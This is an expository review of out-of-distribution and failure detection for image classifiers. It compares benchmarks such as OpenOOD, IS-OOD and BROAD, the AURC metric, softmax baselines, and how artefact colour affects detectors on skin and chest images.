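BROAD treats a corrupted image of a dog as something to detect, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat flagging it as a false alarm. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a "full-spectrum" setting that measures how often detectors raise such false alarms. It uses the same OOD images as the standard setting, but adds to the 45,000 ordinary ImageNet images on the ID side 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over corruption types and severities, and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2.

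The near-OOD images come from two sets of new classes. One, SSB-hard, contains 49,000 images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also includes ImageNet's thousand classes. These images differ from the ID images mainly in content rather than style, so SSB-hard is a fairly clean test of semantic shift. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class.

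| | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.723 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.909 | 0.830 |
| GradNorm | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.903 | 0.835 |

On near-OOD data, the order of the three detectors reversed, although the classifier and the OOD images stayed the same. Most of the other detectors' scores also fell by more than 0.10. MOS, a method that trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, lost the least, falling from 0.729 to 0.662.

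The pooled figures understate how badly the detectors separate new classes from shifted images of known ones. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so the full-spectrum value is a weighted average of two AUROCs:

A(full) = w · A(ordinary) + (1 − w) · A(shifted)

Here w is the share of ordinary images in the ID pool, and A(shifted) compares new-class images with shifted images of known classes. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and the usual version of ImageNetV2 has 10,000, so w is about 0.47. The estimated A(shifted) is then about 0.47 for MSP, 0.50 for SHE and 0.53 for GradNorm. All three scores therefore flag a drawing or a corrupted photograph of a known class about as often as a photograph of a new class.

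Whether that is a fault depends on what the operator uses the flags for. The classifier's accuracy was 76% on the ordinary images and 54% on the whole pool, so it labelled only about 35% of the shifted images correctly. A hospital or a carmaker might want most of the shifted images flagged. Zhang and colleagues object that a system which abstains on such images gives up any ability its classifier has to generalise.

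Training on altered images can help with both aims, but the benefit varies by detector and training method. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result in the benchmark, but raised MSP's only from 0.608 to 0.631. PixMix, a similar method, lowered GradNorm's near-OOD AUROC from 0.627 to 0.611 and its far-OOD AUROC from 0.835 to 0.700, even though it made the classifier more accurate.

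### Increasing the shift by degrees

Both benchmarks sort images into known and new classes by label, which can put an image in the wrong group. ImageNet has a class "African elephant", so a benchmark may count a picture labelled "African bush elephant" as OOD. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare deciding where OOD begins to deciding how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed the doubtful cases when they built ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes meant to keep covariate change small. Long and colleagues kept the doubtful images and measured how far each one is from the ID data.

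Their measurement uses CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of features, giving a picture and its description similar lists. They multiply a feature list f by a matrix W, then treat the first half of the result as semantic (what the picture shows) and the second half as covariate (how it shows it). They learn W from text alone because text is easy to vary. For example, one variant of "a sketch of a dog" could change only the object and another only the style. Training adjusts W until changing the style moves the semantic half less than changing the object does, and moves the covariate half more.

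The semantic shift of a test image x is then its distance from the ID images in the semantic half:

D(x) = min over ID images z of dist(x_sem, z_sem)

They measure covariate shift in the same way, using the other half of the features. To reduce noise, they use the tenth-nearest ID image instead of the nearest. To check the separation, they classified ImageNet's test images with each half alone. The semantic half gave 67.5% accuracy, against 70.1% for the complete features, and the covariate half gave 7.3%, so the separation is good but not perfect.

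The IS-OOD benchmark applies this to 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K and divides each kind of shift into eight levels, which gives 64 subsets. Since real photographs vary little in style, a companion benchmark, Syn-IS, uses images made with an image generator. It combines ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, from "HDR photo" to "papercut", and has 5,000 images for each of the 64 subsets.

For each detector, they report the slope of AUROC against the level of shift. In the table, a slope of 5 means AUROC rises by 0.05 per level. KNN is the nearest-neighbour distance of Sun and colleagues, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before computing the logits.

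| | Semantic, real | Semantic, generated | Covariate, real | Covariate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.59 | 2.33 | −1.95 | 0.23 |
| KNN | 6.64 | 3.30 | −2.18 | 1.71 |
| Mahalanobis | 3.50 | 2.71 | −1.98 | 2.91 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 2.85 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 | −1.03 |

A larger semantic shift was easier to detect in both real and generated images, but the effect of covariate shift differed. Among real photographs, a more unusual style made new classes harder to detect for seven of the eight detectors tested. Among generated images, it made them easier to detect for five of the eight, and the effect reversed between the two sets for six. The difference was large for the Mahalanobis distance, whose slopes imply that detection performance falls by about 0.14 on real images and rises by about 0.20 on generated ones over the seven steps from the lowest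 level of covariate shift to the highest.

Long and colleagues suggest that the size of the style change explains this. The moderate variation among real photographs obscures the features that reveal a new class, but a papercut looks so unlike a photograph that detectors flag it for its style alone. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a synthetic test can get the direction of an effect wrong by making the change too strong.

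Other explanations are possible. Generated images contain patterns of their own that help detectors even at low levels of shift. The levels in Syn-IS come from the text of the prompts, whereas those in IS-OOD come from the images, so level 5 may not mean the same thing in both. ImageNet-21K also contains almost no images with a large covariate shift and a small semantic shift. Of the 43,793 images at the top covariate level, 38,703 are also at the top semantic level, where detection is easiest. If anything, this overlap should have made the decline on real images look smaller.

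### When the in-distribution data change

Developers rarely deploy ImageNet classifiers, so rankings from ImageNet are useful only if they hold for other ID data. The standard results of Zhang and colleagues gave reason to doubt this, because KNN detected near-OOD data better than ASH with CIFAR-10 as ID but worse with ImageNet. KNN had an AUROC of 0.91 with CIFAR-10 and 0.71 with ImageNet. ASH, which discards most of the network's activations before computing the logits, had 0.75 and 0.78.

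More recent detectors often need no training on the ID data. In zero-shot detection, CLIP or a similar vision-language model is given the names of the ID classes and measures how well an image matches them. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such detectors with 17 ID datasets and found the same instability. The table gives FPR95 in percent, where ID is the positive class and lower is better. MaxLogit takes the image's highest similarity to any class name, MCM applies a softmax to the similarities first, and NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of other words from the dictionary database WordNet. The Mahalanobis distance needs some unlabelled ID images as well as the class names.

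| ID data | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75 | 97 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2 | 21 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61 | 22 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 40 | 16 | 97 | 0 | 45 |
| Paintings | 99 | 99 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 39 | 89 |

Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of the OOD images on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average acceptance rate, at 35%, but it accepted 96% of the OOD images when used with ImageNet's classes.

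The mathematics of the scores accounts for some of the reversals. Write ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K for the similarities between an image and the K class names. When the temperature T is large compared with the differences between them, exp(ℓ/T) is roughly 1 + ℓ/T, and the highest softmax probability becomes

MCM(x) ≈ 1/K + (max ℓ − mean ℓ)/(K·T)

MCM therefore measures how far the best match stands out from the rest, which De la Jara and colleagues call sharpness. MaxLogit measures how good the best match is in absolute terms, which they call level. Like MSP, MCM does not change when every similarity rises by the same amount, whereas MaxLogit does. Even an ID satellite image matches none of CLIP's descriptions sharply, so sharpness carries little information and MCM performs at chance. For bird species, the level separates ID from OOD almost perfectly, but MCM does not use it.

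NegLabel fails for a different reason. It is supposed to pick words suited to the ID classes, but the words it picked overlapped by about 90% between datasets. Those words work well for ImageNet but poorly for handwritten digits.

The best detector can also depend on the model. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with two other vision-language models, the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 comparisons. As a remedy, they convert the original score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among ID images and use the lowest of the three, so one abnormal value is enough to flag an image. With CLIP, this cut MCM's average FPR95 on five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%. With all settings frozen, it made five of the ten results on the other two models worse.

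Small differences in these results are hard to trust. Most of the 17 datasets share one pool of OOD images, and nobody removed pictures whose content matches the ID classes, so a detector may lose points for correctly accepting an image that belongs to one of those classes. An older ImageNet benchmark has a similar problem. De la Jara and colleagues measured how closely its OOD images resemble ImageNet photographs. At a threshold that 95% of held-out ImageNet images pass, between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images also passed, and one was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet picture. These problems do not remove the reversals, which also appear on the standard OpenOOD tasks.

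### From corruptions to natural shift

A control experiment in BROAD tests the inference most directly. The photographs with several labels come from COCO, a separate collection, so a detector might flag them because of differences in angle, distance or lighting rather than the number of objects. To rule this out, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected another 2,000 COCO photographs that each show only one of the same 17 ImageNet classes. These unaltered pictures of known classes from a different source are the closest thing in the benchmark to a natural covariate shift.

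Almost none of the scores detected these photographs. On the ResNet-50, the 17 scores had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.59 on the photographs, compared with 0.75 to 0.91 on the corruptions. DICE, the best score on the corruptions, had an AUROC of 0.91 on them but only 0.53 on the photographs. The combined scores had AUROCs no higher than 0.59 on the photographs.

The ranking of scores on corruptions does not predict their ranking on the COCO photographs either. Across the 17 scores, the published figures give a correlation of 0.34 between AUROC on corruptions and AUROC on the photographs, but this falls to −0.06 without two Mahalanobis variants that did poorly on both. However, every AUROC on the photographs is so close to chance that there is little real variation to predict.

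This counts against the inference, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The corruptions were at full strength, and the COCO photographs may be a much milder shift. For most of the classes, Guille-Escuret and colleagues kept the pictures in which the object fills the largest share of the frame, which probably made the photographs more like ImageNet. They also don't report the classifier's accuracy on these photographs. If it labels them as well as it labels ImageNet's test images, most operators would want a detector not to flag them.

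The full-spectrum results offer some support for the inference. The pool of shifted images mixes corruptions with natural changes, but corruptions make up only a fifth of it. Even in the extreme case where MSP ranked every corrupted image as more OOD than every new-class image, the AUROC for the remaining images, all from ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2, would have to be about 0.59 to give the estimated 0.47 for the pool. That is well below the 0.76 for ordinary ID images, so corruptions alone cannot explain the fall, and MSP must also give raised OOD scores to some unaltered images. The same calculation gives 0.62 for SHE and 0.67 for GradNorm, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for ordinary ID images.

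The calculation does not show how much of the effect comes from ImageNet-R and how much from ImageNetV2. ImageNet-R is the more likely source, because it has three times as many images and its cartoons differ from the original photographs far more than ImageNetV2's new photographs do. If so, the detectors respond to corruptions and drastic changes of style but may still miss subtler differences between collections of photographs.

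To settle this question, researchers would need to score each detector separately on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and each severity level of ImageNet-C, always against ordinary in-distribution images. They would then compare results on sets that reduce the classifier's accuracy by the same amount. None of the four papers reports this comparison.

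## Whether a flag finds the wrong predictions

If the purpose of a flag is to catch wrong predictions, a detector that ignores naturally different photographs has done no harm as long as the classifier labels them correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, report a case where this matters a great deal. They trained a classifier on iWildCam, a collection of animal photographs from automatic cameras in the wild. It labelled 76.2% of test photographs from familiar cameras correctly, and 73.2% of photographs from cameras in other places. For 1,000 photographs of each kind, the counts would be:

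| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted (familiar cameras) | 762 | 238 |
| Shifted (new cameras) | 732 | 268 |

A perfect shift detector flags every photograph in the bottom row and no others, so its AUROC for detecting shift is 1. It catches 268 of the 506 errors, or 53%, but also rejects 732 correct labels. Flagging half of the photographs at random would catch 50% of the errors. The perfect shift detector's AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.52.

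A shift detector would be better at finding wrong predictions if the shift lowered accuracy more. In another of their tests, a ViT's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 75.9% on unfamiliar kinds of object. With 1,000 images of familiar kinds and 1,000 of unfamiliar kinds, a perfect shift detector would catch 241 of the 262 errors, or 92%, but about three quarters of its flags would still fall on correct predictions. Every flag on a shifted input is a caught error only when all the shifted inputs belong to new classes. People who monitor whole batches of data make a related distinction between harmful and benign shift.

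### One test for several sources of error

Jaeger and colleagues complain that four research communities claim to prevent silent mistakes but test their methods in incompatible ways. Work on OOD detection mostly uses new classes, and the other three fields mostly use ordinary test images. They therefore ran scores from all four fields on the same sources of error:

- ordinary ID images that the classifier gets wrong
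- the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C
- changes within a known class, which they call sub-class shift
- new classes, such as four digits left out of the training data, or house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles

The sub-class shifts come from four datasets. Two have natural shifts. iWildCam tests on images from new cameras, and CAMELYON-17 tests a tumour classifier on tissue images from a hospital absent from training. The other two are constructed splits. BREEDS groups ImageNet's classes into 13 broad ones and tests on classes within each that were missing from training. A version of CIFAR-100 does the same with that dataset's own broad classes.

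In their test of new classes, Jaeger and colleagues leave out ID images that the classifier got wrong, so the test contains only correctly classified ID images to accept and new-class images to reject. An ordinary OOD benchmark treats every ID image as one to accept, so a score loses points for flagging an ID image that the classifier got wrong.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

One measure of failure detection is the AUROC for errors, the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Jaeger and colleagues object that this measure ignores how many errors the classifier makes. Some methods change the classifier's training, and such a method could raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to spot.

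They prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and with a good confidence score it also lowers risk. With coverages c₀, c₁, … and risks r₀, r₁, … at successive thresholds, the area is

AURC = Σₜ |cₜ − cₜ₋₁| · (rₜ + rₜ₋₁)/2

Suppose a classifier makes five predictions which, from most to least confident, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. With all five accepted, the risk is 2/5, or 0.40. Rejecting the least confident leaves one error in four (0.25), rejecting another leaves one in three (0.33), and rejecting a third leaves none. Each step reduces coverage by 0.2, so the area is

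0.2 × [(0.40 + 0.25)/2 + (0.25 + 0.33)/2 + (0.33 + 0)/2] ≈ 0.157

The table compares this with two other systems. Lower AURC is better.

| Predictions, most to least confident | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ | 60% | 0.83 | 0.157 |
| ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ | 60% | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✓ | 80% | 0.75 | 0.070 |

The last system ranks its error worst but has the best AURC, because it makes only one.

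Something similar happened with ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates how much probability the classifier gave to the true class. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, it had a better AUROC for detecting errors than softmax confidence averaged over many runs with dropout (0.889 against 0.875). But the dropout classifier was more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%) and had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073).

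Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, reject risk-coverage curves because they combine the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its confidence score, which Jaeger and colleagues consider an advantage. An ensemble usually classifies better than a single network, so its curve can be lower even if its confidence is no better at picking out errors. I think the right measure depends on the decision. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) suits someone choosing a complete system, who should care how many errors get through, but someone judging the confidence score alone needs to separate it from the classifier's accuracy. AURC also averages over every threshold, including ones that would send nearly all cases to a person, so an operator who can check only a fixed share of cases by hand should look at the risk at the corresponding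 coverage instead.

### The softmax baseline

Jaeger and colleagues compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a ViT. None of the newer methods beat the softmax baseline across the whole range of tests. The baseline was best or close to best on all ordinary test sets and all covariate shifts, while scores from the OOD literature beat it mainly on new classes from very different datasets.

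"The softmax baseline" covers two scores: plain MSP and its average over 50 runs with dropout. On the convolutional networks, plain MSP came tenth of twelve on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while the dropout average came third. On the ViT, plain MSP had the better AURC on every covariate shift, and the gap was large on tissue from the new hospital (0.063 against 0.304). The dropout version had been slightly better on tissue from the familiar hospitals, so a developer choosing between them on ID data alone would have picked the one that did worse at the new hospital. Most of the gap there came from the classifier, which was 83.4% accurate without dropout and 60.5% accurate with it. The two networks also used different learning rates, chosen on ID images, so dropout may not be the cause.

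They also found that 32-bit arithmetic can make MSP look worse than it is. A confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that they are rounded to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10 this affected 82% of the ViT's predictions. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.859 to 0.949 without changing the network. When a new score beats MSP on a ViT, part of the gain may therefore come from rounding.

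### Corruptions compared with natural changes

The table gives the AUROC of three scores for detecting the ViT's errors. The maximum logit is MSP without the softmax step. The last column is for the four digits left out of training.

| | CIFAR-10 corruptions | CIFAR-100 corruptions | New cameras | New hospital | BREEDS | New digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.928 | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.938 |
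| Maximum logit | 0.919 | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.942 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.861 | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.634 | 0.973 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best at detecting new digits but the worst at detecting errors under every covariate shift. It trailed MSP by about 0.06 on corruptions and by 0.10 to 0.20 on the new cameras, the new hospital and BREEDS, so a test on corruptions alone would have made it look like a tolerable error detector.

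Much of the Mahalanobis distance's deficit on natural shifts comes from the task, since it was already about 0.2 behind MSP on familiar cameras and hospitals. The corruptions were tested on different datasets, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. CIFAR-100 allows a somewhat fairer comparison. The deficit there was 0.055 on corruptions and 0.242 on unseen members of known classes, although the second test used a separate model trained on broader classes. A likely reason for the difference is that heavy blur both moves an image's features and makes the image harder to label, whereas an unfamiliar kind of fish can have unusual features and still be easy to recognize as a fish.

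The ranking of scores on corruptions predicts their ranking on some natural shifts but not others. For the twelve scores on convolutional networks, the published AURC rankings on CIFAR-100 corruptions have a rank correlation of 0.67 with those on the new cameras, 0.76 with those on BREEDS, and −0.11 with those at the new hospital. The best method on the corruptions was a softmax score from a network trained with Deep Gamblers, a loss function that lets the network assign part of its probability to abstaining instead of to an answer. That method came eleventh at the new hospital. ConfidNet, eighth on the corruptions, came first at the new hospital and last on the new cameras.

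These correlations are rough, because several of the twelve scores share a network and results at the new hospital varied a lot between training runs. Even so, they are more encouraging than the previous section's comparison of detectors on corruptions and COCO photographs. One reason may be that AURC partly reflects the classifier's accuracy, and a more accurate classifier tends to do better on many kinds of image.

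A good ranking doesn't guarantee that a threshold will still work on shifted data. Jaeger and colleagues used in-distribution validation images to set a threshold for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 that should have kept the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The threshold worked on ordinary test images, but the error rate exceeded the limit as the corruptions became stronger.

### Defining OOD by the model's mistakes

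In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose that a detector should accept an image x when the deployed classifier's prediction f(x) equals the true label y, and reject it otherwise. The detector should always reject new-class images, because the classifier has no correct label for them. It should reject ID and covariate-shifted images only when the classifier mislabels them. Guérin and colleagues had proposed judging whole sets of images by the model's accuracy on them, and this rule applies the same idea to single images.

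The definition also helps to explain the dispute over covariate shift. If a classifier got every ID image right and every shifted image wrong, a detector should flag all the shifted images. If the classifier got the shifted images right too, the detector should flag none of them, which is the convention in full-spectrum benchmarks. Real classifiers fall between these two cases, so neither convention fits them exactly.

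For ImageNet classifiers, Averly and Chao set each threshold so that 95% of correctly classified ID images passed. They measured separately how many ID errors and new-class images also passed, and how well the detector sorted the covariate-shifted images. No score was best on every measure, and the best score could change with the classifier. MSP often beat more advanced scores at catching errors on both ID and covariate-shifted images, which agrees with Jaeger and colleagues. The errors that more robust classifiers still made on shifted images were also easier to detect.

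A threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified ID images rejects more misclassified images and more new-class images than the conventional threshold, which must accept 95% of all ID images. Misclassified ID images usually have lower confidence than correctly classified ones, so the conventional threshold has to be looser to accept many of them.

However, the definition treats a lucky guess as a success. A two-class tumour classifier that cannot interpret images from a new scanner might guess at random. If half of the images show tumours, it will be right about half the time, and the definition would have a detector accept those images and reject the rest. No score could do that, because nothing in the images separates the correct guesses from the incorrect ones. A hospital would want all of the images flagged, which a plain shift detector would do. The definition works best when the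 classifier still has some skill on the shifted data. It also makes OOD status depend on the model, so retraining the classifier changes which images a detector should reject, and checking the detector requires true labels.

### Errors without a deliberate shift

Bernhardt and colleagues tested whether confidence scores can catch a classifier's errors on ordinary inputs, which may make up most of its inputs once deployed. They compared nine scores on six medical tasks involving colon tissue, kidney cells, organs in CT scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, breast tumours on ultrasound, and diabetic eye disease. They did not set out to test shifted data, although the training and test images of colon tissue came from different clinical centres.

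No advanced method, including ensembles and several methods that need much more computation, consistently beat the softmax score. The result held when the researchers repeated most of the comparison with two other network designs. To make the comparison fair, they trained all the networks with dropout and, where they could, attached the different scores to the same classifier. Some earlier studies had compared dropout methods with a softmax score from a network trained without dropout, which can confuse the effect of the training with that of the score.

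Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles gave the best calibration on corrupted photographs. On the medical images, ensembles improved accuracy on all six tasks but did not consistently improve error detection. Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation to show why calibration and error detection can differ. One model's confidence equals its true probability p of being correct, while a second model gives the same answers with confidence 0.9 + 0.1p. The second model is very overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.45 compared with 0.02 for the first. But both models rank their predictions in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

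TrustScore, which compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class, did well on some tasks but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly. A distance-based score's success on one medical task is therefore not a good reason to choose it for another.

The softmax score is not good enough, even though it is hard to beat. On every task, some scores detected errors with an AUROC above 0.75. But on most tasks, a threshold that rejected 20% of correct predictions still let through a large share of the errors.

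### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that no adjustment to these scores will make them reliable OOD detectors. They say a classifier may never learn the features that distinguish OOD inputs, as in their example of cats and dogs. Even if it does learn them, a detector given only ID data cannot identify which features they are.

To test whether a model's features contain the information needed to separate ID from OOD images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both, an advantage no real detector has. The classifier still made errors on difficult test sets such as ImageNet-OOD, which is good evidence that much of the needed information is missing. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but that is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would pick up.

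For the second problem, they used the OOD images to decide how many of the main directions of variation the Mahalanobis distance should keep. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs, so a developer could not choose the directions in advance.

Li and colleagues object to uncertainty-based scores because an ambiguous ID image can also produce an uncertain prediction. To test this, they used only ImageNet photographs that show several objects as the ID images. The AUROC of logit-based scores against ImageNet-OOD fell to about 0.6. OOD images can also get confident predictions. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP accepted an average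 of 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images.

They then tried the usual remedies:

- **Larger models.** On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77% of OOD images with a ResNet-50 and still accepted 56% with a very large ViT trained on internet-scale data.
- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about a set of unrelated images helped it detect most new classes. It also lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%.
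- **An extra class for "other".** A classifier of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice.
- **Uncertainty about the model's parameters.** This shrinks as ID training data accumulate, even though just as many unfamiliar inputs exist as before.

Modelling the ID data directly does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

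P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

A density model estimates only p(x | ID), so a model that fits the ID data better can be worse at detecting OOD data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that fits the ID data perfectly assigns −3 and +3 the same low density, although OOD data are almost never near −3, and has an AUROC of 0.86. A bad model with its mean far below zero scores larger numbers as more likely to be OOD, which is the best possible rule here, and has an AUROC of 0.92.

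### Is error detection the right goal anyway?

Work by Jaeger and colleagues and by Averly and Chao predates this argument but suggests a reply to it. If an operator wants to catch errors, a score should often measure doubt about which known label is correct. Flagging a photograph of several objects is a false alarm for a shift detector, but it may be sensible for an error detector, because the classifier could easily name the wrong object.

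In one experiment, Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the sentences came from image captions instead of the broader range of texts the model had trained on, MSP accepted about 96% of the pairs at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID pairs, so it did not detect the change. But the caption pairs have the same three possible labels, and if the model judged them as accurately as familiar text, there was little reason to flag them. Li and colleagues do not report that accuracy for this experiment, so we cannot tell whether missing the shift was a failure.

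Li and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say many applications should handle noisy images or data from a new hospital well instead of flagging them, and that designers build networks to be insensitive to such changes. Using the same network's confidence to detect these changes works against that aim.

The reply is weaker for new classes. If a model that wasn't trained on dogs confidently labels one as a truck, MSP misses it, and this is a failure whether the goal is to catch errors or OOD inputs. How often this happens varies a lot. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, MSP on a pretrained ViT separated correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from the new classes of CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.972. On ImageNet-OOD, however, MSP accepted more than half of the new-class images with every model that Li and colleagues tried. An operator who expects new classes therefore needs to test for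 them separately, using classes as similar to the known ones as those likely to appear in practice.

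## Ink, colour charts and pasted squares in skin and chest images

Testing a detector on new classes reveals little about how it handles a known class with something extra in the picture, such as an ink mark beside a mole. Detectors catch some of these extras, called artefacts, and miss others. In *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) found that the performance of some methods varied drastically between detection tasks, and their test data included chest X-rays. Konstantinos Kamnitsas, a co-author, then looked for the causes with colleagues at the University of Oxford. In the group's largest study, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect*, Anthony and colleagues tested whether an artefact's colour was one of the causes, using both synthetic and real artefacts.

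### Similar and dissimilar colours

They compared 40 detectors on seven benchmarks. Most detectors have settings to choose, such as which network layer supplies the features, and the comparison covered 3,795 configurations in all. They trained each classifier 25 times from different random starting points.

For the synthetic test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell chest X-rays with an enlarged heart from X-rays with no findings. They pasted a square covering 1% of the image at a random position on each of 1,282 held-out scans, and varied the square's brightness. The real artefacts came from their hand-sorted skin archive, which has 8,964 photographs with colour charts and 2,358 with ink. They labelled these artefacts by colour. The skin classifier, trained on clean photographs, classified lesions as benign or malignant. They also used small sets of factory photographs of ink-marked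 pills and metal nuts.

To define similarity, they averaged the red, green and blue values of the region the classifier relies on, which for skin photographs is the lesion. Lesions averaged (176, 116, 77) and orange charts (207, 123, 48), a distance of √(31² + 7² + 29²) ≈ 43 from the lesion colour. They called chart colours closer than 90 similar (red, orange and yellow) and the rest dissimilar (green, blue, black and grey). The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since yellow is at 86 and grey at 100. Among the inks, they counted red as similar and purple, black and green as dissimilar.

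Most detectors performed better on artefacts that resembled the lesion, contrary to what one would expect. Anthony and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink than on black ink, but their wording doesn't make clear whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. The AUROC on red ink was 0.77, so the AUROC on black ink would be about 0.59 if the difference is relative and 0.46 if it is in percentage points.

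The effect takes its name from a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. In later experiments, people noticed an unexpected object more often when it resembled what they were watching.

The table gives AUROCs for the ResNet-18 classifier. Residual measures the part of an image's features that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

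| | Mahalanobis | KNN | Residual | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 0.770 | 0.857 | 0.660 | 0.698 |
| Other ink | 0.636 | 0.701 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
| Similar charts | 0.967 | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.575 |
| Similar charts, recoloured black | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.672 | 0.553 |
| Dissimilar charts | 0.954 | 0.906 | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Dissimilar charts, recoloured like a lesion | 0.961 | 0.890 | 0.699 | 0.617 |

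The colours that detectors missed still lowered the model's accuracy. Anthony and colleagues report in their conference slides that a ResNet-18 was 90.8% accurate on ID images and 74.3% accurate on OOD images. Purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9, so a hospital would want a detector to flag both.

### Results by family

Anthony and colleagues sort the detectors into four families. Feature-based detectors use the classifier's hidden layers, and confidence-based detectors use its output or second-to-last layer. A third family changes how the classifier trains, and a fourth uses a separate model.

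Averaged over real ink and real charts, AUROC was 7.1 points (0.071) lower on dissimilar colours for the 17 feature-based detectors and 1.5 points lower for the 13 confidence-based ones. The average drop was 6.5 points for the five detectors with altered training and 6.8 for the five separate models, but the separate models ranged from a drop of 13.9 points to a gain of 2.3. Anthony and colleagues describe only one detector, a reconstruction method based on a diffusion model, as free of the drop on all three skin benchmarks. It takes 4.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Mahalanobis distance.

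The large difference between the first two families comes entirely from the ink. The published AUROCs give these average drops, in points:

| | Ink | Charts | Recoloured charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 12.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Confidence-based | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The archive has only 22 photographs with red ink alone, against more than 2,300 with one of the other colours. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.77 on 22 OOD images has a standard error of about 0.06, so the Mahalanobis distance's gap of 0.13 is only about twice the standard error. Anthony and colleagues tested the difference between red and green ink over the 25 trained classifiers and obtained a p-value of about 3 in a million. But every classifier was tested on the same 22 red marks, so the result shows that the gap persists when the classifier is retrained, not that it would appear with another 22 marks.

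Their choice of settings probably adds to the gap. They report the configuration with the highest average AUROC for each kind of artefact. There were 66 layers to choose from for the Mahalanobis distance, and picking the best of 66 noisy results inflates the reported AUROC more when there are fewer images. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

The charts provide firmer evidence of a smaller effect. Anthony and colleagues kept only charts that cover less than 10% of the image, because detectors caught larger ones almost perfectly in every colour. That left 947 photographs with similar colours and 1,186 with dissimilar ones. Of the 30 feature-based and confidence-based detectors, 29 did better on the similar colours. The drop on dissimilar colours was often slight, though. For the Mahalanobis distance, it was 1.3 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.3 on both a VGG16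 (an older convolutional network) and a vision transformer.

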